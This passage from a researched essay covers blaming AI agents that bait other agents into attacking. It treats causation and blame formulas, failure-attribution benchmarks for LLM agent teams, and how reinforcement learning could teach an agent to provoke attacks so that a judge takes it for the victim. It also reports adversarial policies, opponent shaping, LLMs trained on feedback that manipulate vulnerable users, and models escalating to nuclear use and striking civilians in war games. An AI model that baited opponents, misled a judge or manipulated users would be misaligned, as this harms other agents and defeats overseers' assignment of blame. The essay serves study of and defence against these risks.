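If C had not flooded the queue, the deletion would have depended on A's flood, so A's flood is an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is C's. The second half of condition 2 excludes backups that had no effect. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, but his rock never hit it, so his throw isn't a cause. Likewise, C's flood would not be a cause if it had reached the queue after B had deleted the jobs.

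Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of responsibility*, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), this measure predicted people's judgements in a group game better than a simple counterfactual model did.

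With two floods, A and C each have a degree of 1/2 and B has a degree of 1. With only A's flood, both A and B have a degree of 1, so this measure can't rank a lone provocateur against its target either. It also lets provocateurs dilute their responsibility. If ten agents flood the queue and one flood would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/10. An operator who finds that one team runs all ten should count them as a single party.

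### When agents react to each other

Halpern and Pearl's definition can go wrong when one agent's move depends on another's. Triantafyllou and colleagues studied this problem using decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes, which model several agents acting repeatedly, each with limited information.

In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. The latest version of Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because, with the assassin's choice of wine held fixed, the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

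In another example, an assassin poisons the victim's water at the first opportunity and would have done so at the second if the first had passed. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, this reserve plan halves the assassin's responsibility, from 1 to 1/2. Provocateurs may have a similar plan. If A had not flooded the queue, it might have locked B's files, with the same result. The flood alone would then fail a but-for test.

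Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that avoids both results. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative history. Otherwise, the action belongs to the contingency. Their measure of responsibility also excludes an agent's own reserve plans, so the assassin's degree stays at 1. In the simple cluster case, their definition still covers both A and B.

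To see how often the definitions of causation differ, researchers simulated 250 games of Goofspiel, a card-bidding game, between two teams of two, and looked for the choices that had kept one team from winning. In at least half of the games where that team made 12 moves, the latest Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified two or more of the moves, and the but-for test misclassified three or more. Correcting these errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method.

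The calculations assumed that the investigator knew every player's strategy and every random event, which is rarely true outside a simulation. They also searched all alternative moves, which quickly becomes impractical. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to reduce the computation.

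### What the agent expected and what restraint would have cost

An agent can cause harm without having had any reason to expect it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use a measure by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner that takes the agent's beliefs into account. An agent's blameworthiness for an outcome, compared with one alternative action, is

(p − p′) × (N − k) / N.

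Here p is how likely the agent thought the outcome was given what it did, and p′ is how likely it thought the same outcome was under the alternative. k now stands for the alternative's extra cost to the agent. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes costs count for less. Negative values of p − p′ and k count as zero. The judge uses whichever alternative gives the highest score.

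Suppose A expected the flood to raise the chance of a deletion from 5 to 70 per cent, and holding back would have cost it 2. B knew that deleting the jobs would destroy the results, but waiting would have cost it 6. With N = 10, A scores 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 and B scores 1 × 0.4 = 0.40, so A is more to blame. With N = 20, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.70. The order changes when N is about 13. The theory doesn't fix N, so which agent is more to blame depends on how far the judge thinks costs excuse an action.

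The judge also has to decide which losses from holding back would reduce A's blame. If losing the chance to have B suspended is one of them, A becomes less blameworthy the more it wanted B to strike. A judge who wants to discourage baiting should therefore exclude whatever the provocateur hoped to gain from the attack.

An agent's ignorance also lowers its score. If A expected the flood to raise the chance only from 5 to 10 per cent, it scores 0.04. The judge can instead use the beliefs that the agent should have had, as people do with a drunk driver who thought he was safe. Naumov's *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) sets a stricter condition, that an agent is to blame only if it knew how to prevent the outcome.

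### Dividing the expected harm

Every member of a group can have close to zero blameworthiness even when the group is plainly at fault. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so he believes his own choice makes no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the blame of the whole group, based on how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate. They then divide that blame among the fishermen using the *Shapley value*, a 1953 formula for dividing what a group produces together.

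The Shapley value adds the parties one at a time, records how much each adds to the total, and averages these amounts over every possible order. It is the only method in which the shares add up to the total, renaming the parties doesn't change the shares, and a party that contributes more to every possible group never receives a smaller share.

The same method can divide expected harm. Suppose the delay from A's flood causes 1 unit of harm and losing the results causes 8. Without the flood, the expected harm from B's readiness to strike is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. With both the flood and B's readiness, the expected harm is 1 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.6.

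| | B would never strike | B is ready to strike |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't provoke** | 0 | 0.4 |
| **A provokes** | 1 | 6.6 |

With two parties there are only two orders:

| Order of adding the parties | Harm added by A | Harm added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 5.6 |
| B, then A | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Under a rule that the first to strike is to blame, B gets 5.6 and A gets 1, the same as in the first order. This rule treats the flood as background and counts only what B added. B's team would prefer the reverse order, which treats B's temper as the background.

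The Shapley value assigns A a slightly larger share of the harm than B, but this has little to do with baiting. Combining the flood with B's temper adds 5.2 to the harm they would do separately, and the method splits this equally, giving 2.6 to each. A's share is larger only because the flood does more harm by itself than B's temper does. If A had used a harmless insult with the same effect on B, A's share would be 2.6 and B's would still be 3.0. Many provocations do little direct harm, so the Shapley value will often assign a larger share to the target than to the provocateur.

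The result also depends on how the judge counts the parties. If B needs a second program's approval for every deletion, three parties contribute to the extra harm. A's share then falls to 2.7, even though its conduct is the same, and the combined share of B and the second program is 3.9.

These figures describe the risk before anyone knows what B will do. Once B has deleted the results, the total harm is 9. If we assume that provocation never stops B from striking when it otherwise would, A's share becomes 4.7 and B's 4.3. If B holds back, A is responsible for 1 and B for nothing. A judge who uses expected harm would assign A 3.6 in both cases, and one who uses actual harm would let A benefit from B's restraint. The Korean courts disagreed about much the same question after North Korea held back.

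Friedenberg and Halpern's model allows each agent only one action, so it would have to be extended to cover a long exchange. They note that Ferey and Dehez (2016) applied the Shapley value to lawsuits in which the damage from each act depends on earlier ones, and that the results fit some case law.

### Automated failure attribution

Researchers are already trying to automate part of this work for teams of language models. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked language models to identify which agent made the mistake that caused a team to fail, and at which step. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, which is a but-for test. When a log contains several decisive mistakes, they blame the earliest.

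GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step in only 14.2 per cent when it read the log one step at a time. Averaged over the same two kinds of system, random guessing would have scored about 21 per cent for the agent and 12 per cent for the step. On the longest logs, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero. Human experts also struggled, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels.

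*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low scores partly to the assumption that each failure has one correct answer. For the study, three experts independently examined 289 logs, and in up to about 60 per cent of cases they disagreed about which step caused the failure. For example, one expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Language models, when sampled several times, found many of the steps that different experts had named.

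Later benchmarks have given higher scores. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Each began as a successful run into which an error was inserted, and was kept only if it then failed, so the step that caused the failure is known. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested models on one part of Who&When Pro and on two other benchmarks, AFTraj and Aegis. The scores below aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ.

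| Benchmark | Model | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o | Name the responsible agent | 53.5% |
| Who&When | GPT-4o | Find the decisive step | 14.2% |
| Who&When Pro (311 runs) | GPT-4.1 | Find the faulty step | 58.8% |
| Who&When Pro (311 runs) | Claude Sonnet 5 | Find the faulty step | 57.2% |
| Who&When Pro (311 runs) | o3 | Find the faulty step | 56.3% |
| AFTraj | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Find the first faulty turn | 60.7% |
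| AFTraj | GPT-4.1 | Find the first faulty turn | 50.3% |
| Aegis | GPT-4.1 | Name exactly the faulty agents | 20.7% |

A high score on such a test doesn't prove that a model understood the failure. In the 311 runs, a simple word-based classifier that read each step separately found every error. Inserting the error had also stopped the agent from recording its reasoning afterwards, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7 per cent of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100 per cent, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. The untrained models lost at most 9 points, so they weren't relying on that shortcut.

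The untrained models depended on the agents' written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it, the models' accuracy fell to between 11 and 15 per cent. This matters for baiting because a provocateur's stated reasons may be missing or false.

Xu and Gao also found that a program that blamed every agent scored 49.2 per cent on one of Aegis's standard measures, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0 per cent. The measure gave partial credit for answers that mixed guilty and innocent agents. When only the exact set counted as correct, blaming everyone scored 1.5 per cent. A but-for test that names both the provocateur and the target is similarly unlikely to miss a responsible party, but it doesn't help distinguish between the two.

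### The earliest mistake or the last chance

In cases of baiting, the choice of rule can matter more than the accuracy of the model. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, blame falls on the earliest decisive mistake, which would be A's flood if the judge considers it a mistake.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead selects the latest step at which having the agent decide again still makes a measurable difference. The system goes back to a step, lets the same agent decide again, and runs the rest many times to see how often the outcome changes. It selects the latest such step because going back to an early one also lets every later agent decide differently, which can make even an irrelevant early step seem important.

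In the cluster case, that step is B's deletion, because B would hold back in about 30 per cent of the reruns. But if B always deletes the jobs after a flood, letting it decide again changes nothing, and the rule selects A's flood instead. B can therefore escape blame by retaliating every time. If A also always floods the queue, rerunning either decision changes nothing, and the rule identifies no cause. The investigator would then have to force one of them to act differently, which Shah's system also allows.

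The system can also divide responsibility using the Shapley value. In an artificial test where a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong, it assigned the steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to equal shares of the true total of 0.91. Shah tested the system only on small models with known answers and on simulated tools, because replaying an agent that sends real payments or deletes real files could repeat the damage.

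*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether the repair it suggests works, and acknowledges that the repaired step may not be the earliest cause. This method is sensible for debugging but could mislead a judge deciding who was responsible. For example, restricting B's power to delete files may be the easiest way to prevent another loss even if A planned the whole incident.

Some failures are caused by inaction. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed customer-service tasks and looked for the first change to the database that made success impossible. Most of the failures had no such change, because the agent had failed to do something. In a conflict, a party that never tried to calm things down would be equally hard to find in a log of actions.

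### What the numbers leave out

All of these benchmarks test for mistakes, but a provocation isn't a mistake from the provocateur's point of view. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula includes what an agent expected, but not what it wanted. Two agents that flood the queue with the same expectations and costs get the same score, even if one hopes for a deletion and the other dreads it.

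*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists five factors that theories of human judgement consider: whether a person acted intentionally, acted freely, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. The formula covers foresight, accounts for prevention by comparing alternatives, and treats pressure as a cost, but it has no term for duty.

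The formula has no term for rights either. The woman in Ferzan's example, whom a bully has threatened to shoot if she leaves her house, expects that going out will make a shooting much more likely. The formula therefore assigns her blame for the shooting, and assigns less only if staying home would burden her heavily. It would treat the Birmingham marchers the same way. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that courts consider how far someone departed from legal norms, which their definition leaves out.

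Rights also affect the baseline from which a judge measures harm. If A's quota entitled it to fill the queue, the operator may treat the flood as normal use and hold B responsible for everything that followed. If the quota was only a technical limit and A had a duty to leave room for others, the operator may treat B's reaction as foreseeable and hold A responsible for most of the harm. The operator would therefore have to interpret the cluster's rules before calculating A's share of the expected harm, which could be as low as 1 or as high as 6.2.

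## How trained agents could learn to bait

If A's developers reward it in training whenever the operator finds that another agent attacked it, A may learn to provoke attacks without anyone telling it to deceive.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training method makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it will choose each action in each situation. The method strengthens any behaviour that scores well, even if the developers never considered it.

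### A reward for looking like the victim

Suppose a judge sees only the first blow. With the constructed payoffs used earlier, an agent gets 0 for staying quiet, −4 for striking first, and an average of −1 + 0.7 × 3 = 1.1 for provoking a target that retaliates 70 per cent of the time.

The agent keeps a score for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to their scores. All the scores start at zero, so it begins by choosing each action a third of the time, for an average reward of −0.97. A *policy gradient* method then changes each score by

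step size × probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward).

With a step size of 1, the first two steps have these effects:

| Action | Average reward | First change in score | Probability after one step | Probability after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay quiet | 0 | +0.32 | 37% | 27% |
| Strike first | −4 | −1.01 | 10% | 5% |
| Provoke | 1.1 | +0.69 | 53% | 68% |

The probability of provoking rises the most. The probability of staying quiet also rises at first, but only because striking first does so badly that it pulls the average payoff below zero. After one step the average is positive, and the probability of staying quiet starts to fall. A real agent doesn't know these averages in advance, so it estimates the changes from games it has played, as Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) do in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

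Now suppose the judge detects the provocation half the time and then treats the agent as the attacker. Provoking is worth −1 + 0.7 × (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4) = −1.35, and staying quiet becomes the best choice. The first training step raises staying quiet to 53 per cent and leaves provoking almost unchanged at 34 per cent, because provoking is still better than striking first. Provoking declines from the second step onwards.

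The penalty matters as well as the detection rate. If the judge detects half the provocations but only withholds the reward for those, provoking is still worth 0.05, slightly more than staying quiet.

### Leading an opponent into a mistake

Agents can learn from wins and losses alone how to make an opponent defeat itself. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied contests between simulated humanoid robots. They took opponents that had trained for at least 680 million time steps, stopped their learning, and trained a new agent, the adversary, to beat them. The adversary received a positive reward at the end of each game it won and a negative one otherwise. It trained for less than 3 per cent as long as its opponents had.

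In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversary, playing as the blocker, never stood up and lay on the ground in contorted positions, yet it won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of the time, so the adversary had been winning because of how the runner reacted to seeing it.

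A sumo game came closer to baiting. A wrestler who falls over loses, so the adversary couldn't lie down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. The opponent's own attack made it lose, but the rules penalised the fall, and no observer judged who had started the fight. Adversaries trained against two other opponents won only 62 and 45 per cent of their games, fewer than ordinary wrestlers did.

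An agent can also learn to get itself hit if it is rewarded for it. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a study of attacks on reinforcement learning, trained an agent in the video game Boxing to maximise its opponents' scores, while the opponents learned to keep those scores low. The agent stopped punching and moved its head into the opponent's fist. However, it only ran into punches and did not provoke them.

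Even highly skilled opponents can be vulnerable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. One adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting by luring it into letting a large group of its stones be captured. The adversaries themselves lost to human amateurs.

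An earlier adversary beat a version of KataGo that doesn't look ahead by exploiting the computer scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass, then passed too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It was ahead because a few of its stones prevented KataGo from scoring a large area. It won 99.9 per cent of games this way. A judge who mechanically blames whoever struck first may be similarly easy to exploit.

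### Finding the bait and waiting for the verdict

An agent can't learn the value of an action it never tries. Suppose the target retaliates only after three provocations in a row, and the untrained agent provokes on one move in ten. It will then provoke three times in a row in only one of every 1,000 three-move sequences. Every shorter attempt lowers its reward without triggering retaliation, so training may discourage provocation before the agent discovers what it can gain.

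Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem, because an untrained adversary would almost always lose to KataGo. They first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones once it was winning often enough. A developer could accidentally set up the same progression for baiting. An agent that meets many different opponents will probably meet some that retaliate at the slightest provocation, and it could practise on them before learning to provoke calmer ones.

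The agent must also connect the verdict with a provocation that may have happened many moves earlier. Many training methods discount later rewards. In one experiment, Foerster and colleagues discounted them by 4 per cent per step. At that rate, provoking in the constructed example is worthwhile only if the verdict arrives within 18 steps. At 1 per cent per step, the limit is 73 steps. If the developers give one undiscounted reward at the end, there is no limit, but a long delay still makes it harder to tell which action earned the reward.

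The agent will learn to bait only if the reward also doesn't penalise provocation. If the developers deducted more than 1.1 from the reward for each provocation, baiting would no longer increase the agent's reward, even if the judge never noticed it. But they would first need a way to recognise provocations, and the agent may find a kind that they didn't think to list.

### Targets that learn restraint

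A target that keeps losing verdicts has a reason to stop retaliating, and baiting no longer benefits the baiter once the target's chance of retaliating, q, falls below one third.

Suppose each adverse verdict reduces the target's chance of retaliating by a tenth of its current value. Starting from 70 per cent, the chance falls below one third after eight verdicts. By then the provocateur has provoked the target about 17 times and gained about 7 in total. If it keeps training against the same target, it should unlearn the tactic.

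The provocateur can gain again when it meets new targets. If it can recognise them, each one adds another 7 to its gain. If it can't, the result depends on what share of the targets it meets are new. When new targets retaliate 70 per cent of the time and experienced ones 10 per cent, provoking produces a gain on average as long as that share is more than about 39 per cent.

Software may provide a steady supply of targets that don't learn. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. A frozen model that retaliates will keep retaliating under the same conditions. Retraining it may protect it only against the provocations its developers know about. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against one adversary, it resisted that adversary, but a new one trained in the same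 way could still beat it.

KataGo's developer added positions from known attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary won 56 per cent of games against the updated program, even when KataGo searched extensively before each move. The original attack had won more often against the program before this training.

### Shaping what the opponent learns

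A more capable provocateur could try to influence what the target learns. In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses actions partly for their effect on how another agent's policy will change. Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for this called LOLA. An ordinary learner, which researchers call naive, treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. A LOLA agent instead estimates its reward after the opponent's next learning step:

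V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

V₁ is the agent's expected reward, θ₁ and θ₂ describe the two policies, and Δθ₂ is the change the opponent is about to make. The last term is large when that change benefits the agent. Because Δθ₂ depends partly on the agent's behaviour, the agent can adjust its behaviour to steer the change.

In the constructed example, a provocateur benefits when the target becomes more willing to retaliate. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.7 turns an average loss of 0.1 per provocation into a gain of 1.1. LOLA's extra term would therefore favour behaviour that teaches the target to retaliate, such as letting the target's first few retaliations succeed. This follows from the formula, but Foerster and colleagues didn't test it.

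They mainly tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Two naive learners nearly always ended up defecting. Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that this surprised the researchers, who had not programmed the strategy. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation, but a provocateur can reliably get an agent to retaliate if it answers every hostile act.

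LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and requires the opponent's policy and learning method to be known or estimated. M-FOS, the agent introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), works without information about how the opponent learns. It plays a series of games, between which the opponent updates its policy, and is trained to maximise its total reward over the whole series. In the simplest games, its input still included the opponent's current policy. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, it played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between extorting it and defecting.

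Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the idea to language models, using two copies of a small Google model, gemma-2-2b-it. One copy updated after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games, so it learned from several of its opponent's updates at once. Giving an ordinary learner extra information about past moves didn't have the same effect.

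The next table compares these results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. The one who swerves loses a little, and both lose heavily if neither swerves. The studies used different scoring scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | −1.99 each | −1.28 | −1.54 |
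| Lu and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | −1.98 each | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Lu and colleagues | Chicken | 0 each | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In every case the shaper taught its opponent to give way, by cooperating or swerving, which is closer to coercion than to baiting. Keeping a target aggressive might be harder, because a target that loses whenever the shaper retaliates should learn to stop. But shapers can keep a learner in a pattern that harms it. The naive learner that faced M-FOS averaged −2.14, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least −2. Its small learning steps never caught up with M-FOS's policy changes.

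Shaping can also end badly when both sides try it. In Chicken, a LOLA agent often drives straight ahead to teach its opponent to swerve. Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each in a game where a crash scores −100. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they assume they can shape an opponent without having to adapt to its shaping. Two provocateurs could similarly end up fighting, each expecting the other to get the blame.

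Some targets adapt during a conflict without learning permanently. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against many randomly chosen strategies. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy from the moves so far and respond well within the same game. They then stopped training it and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort cooperation by exploiting the first agent's adaptability.

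A language model without memory between conversations has a similar weakness. It may learn to ignore a provocateur during one conversation and be just as easy to provoke in the next. But when Weis and colleagues let two extorting agents keep learning against each other, both became more cooperative. Agents trained in a mixed population of learners and fixed strategies also ended up cooperating. Baiting might disappear in the same way if every potential target could also learn to bait, although the game in that study had no judge to reward either side for being attacked.

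### Learning under public sanctions

When other agents punish whoever strikes first, the sanctions become part of both the target's and the provocateur's training. Two experiments show how agents learn from sanctions, though neither involved baiting.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained agents to forage for berries, including a poisonous kind. The poison took effect only after a delay, so the agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when other agents punished any agent that ate it. Adding a ban on a harmless berry improved the group's results further, because it gave the agents more practice in enforcing rules.

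Punishing first blows could help targets in the same way, by making the penalty for retaliating immediate. Targets would learn restraint sooner, and baiting would stop benefiting provocateurs sooner. But the agents also learned to enforce a ban on something harmless, which suggests that enforcers may punish a visible breach without considering the harm behind it, as provocateurs need them to.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues let every agent see all the punishments in its group. Each agent learned to predict which behaviour the group disapproved of and had a built-in motive to punish it. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they helped the group. If the early punishments all targeted whoever struck first, such agents would probably copy that standard, and a short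 look-back window could become the norm without anyone choosing it.

### Imitation, approval and reputation

Agents could also learn baiting from human writing. Language models are first trained to predict text that includes many accounts of how to goad an enemy or make a rival look unreasonable. If a model can already produce such behaviour, reinforcement learning can make it more frequent without the model having to discover it by chance.

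Developers also train models on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training favours the kind they choose. If raters read only the end of a quarrel between two agents, they will probably prefer the one that stays polite to the one that becomes abusive, even if the polite one caused the quarrel with a series of small slights earlier on. Jordan and Kouchaki found that people give victims extra moral credit, which could strengthen this preference.

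In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were open to manipulation, even when these were only 2 per cent of users, and behaved properly with the rest. A model trained on raters' approval might likewise learn to bait only easily provoked opponents, which would make the behaviour hard to notice in average results. But the manipulated users in that experiment gave the approval themselves, whereas a baiting model would provoke an opponent to win approval from someone else.

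A third possibility is selection, which doesn't require any individual agent to learn. Suppose a platform starts with 1 per cent provocateurs and regularly replaces agents that have poor reputations with copies of those that have good ones. If provocateurs look like victims and so leave 11 per cent more copies per round than quiet agents, they will outnumber the quiet agents after 45 rounds. In practice their advantage should shrink as they spread, since baiting works best when it is rare.

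The reputation rule also matters. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched 4,096 combinations of reputation rules and strategies for those that keep cooperation stable, and found eight. All eight allow a member in good standing to refuse help to someone with a bad reputation without losing that standing. Such a rule would protect a target that responds to provocation by withdrawing help, but only if the provocations had already damaged the provocateur's reputation.

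### A prediction without a direct test

A brief search found no experiment in which an agent learned to bait an opponent to win a third party's support, though it could easily have missed one, especially if the behaviour was studied under another name. For now, the claim that training can produce baiting is a prediction based on simple calculations and on experiments with the separate abilities involved.

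Some experiments do include third parties. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had six language-model agents negotiate over a project such as an airport. In one version, they told an agent to sabotage the talks by pushing for deals that one party would oppose and the others might support. The saboteur's success depended on how the other parties responded, as a provocateur's does. But it was following an instruction, not a tactic learned from rewards, and it was trying to isolate its victim, not provoke an attack.

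A direct test could add a judge to the games that Garcia Segura and colleagues used. Their model was small, had only one opponent and chose among fixed one-word moves, so the test would also need to add a minor hostile move that has little downside for the agent and sometimes makes the opponent retaliate. One group of agents would train with a judge that sees only the first serious attack, and another with a judge that sees every move and penalises provocation. If the prediction is right, the first group should use the minor move more often than the second, and should stop using it when the opponent no longer retaliates. If both groups used it equally often, the judge's verdict would probably not be the cause of the baiting.

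## What language models do as parties to simulated conflicts

Researchers have often put off-the-shelf language models in charge of imaginary countries. These experiments provide plenty of evidence that models escalate, some that they deceive, and almost none that they provoke an opponent to get it to attack.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

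On each turn, a model assesses the situation and its rival's honesty, then predicts the rival's next move. It then chooses a public signal, in which it declares what it intends to do, and a private action, which may be different. Both sides move at the same time and see each other's choices only afterwards.

Payne scores the 30 possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models see only descriptions of them. The side that acts more aggressively gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that makes them more severe, and only the side that has the accident knows it was accidental.

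Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The results below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

### How far the models escalated

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games, the figure in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The mildest signal only announces that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but this seems to count every action numbered 450 or higher. Two of those actions are threats of a strategic attack, so the true share may be lower. All-out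 nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the scoring, a model that conceded while its rival pressed on would have lost territory faster.

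After 285 threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y", the rival de-escalated on the next turn 27 per cent of the time, and otherwise held steady or escalated. This resembles the provocation effect, but the tournament had no control group like the one in Dafoe and colleagues' survey, so rivals might have escalated just as often without the threats.

Earlier simulations with more countries also found escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 in three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model in these simulations escalated at first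 and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured legal risk in 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average civilian casualty score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These measures don't show who provoked whom, but a provocateur would gain a lot from an opponent that hits civilians when it retaliates.

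Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis simulations. In the simulations with two rounds, both the students and the models tended to choose harsher actions in the second round. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and showed little adversarial reasoning. Some of these models are closely related to the ones that wrote about exploiting a rival's weakness in Payne's games, so the style of reasoning seems to depend heavily on the exercise.

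### What changes when the prompt changes

Elbaum and Panter repeated the calm version of the eight-country simulation with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and tried simple changes. One was lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Another was having the model write private thoughts before acting, either about balancing its goals against the risks or about de-escalation.

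| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Thoughts about goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. These results come from ten runs of each version with a single model. The score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its goals, so a country that conceded everything without escalating would still score well.

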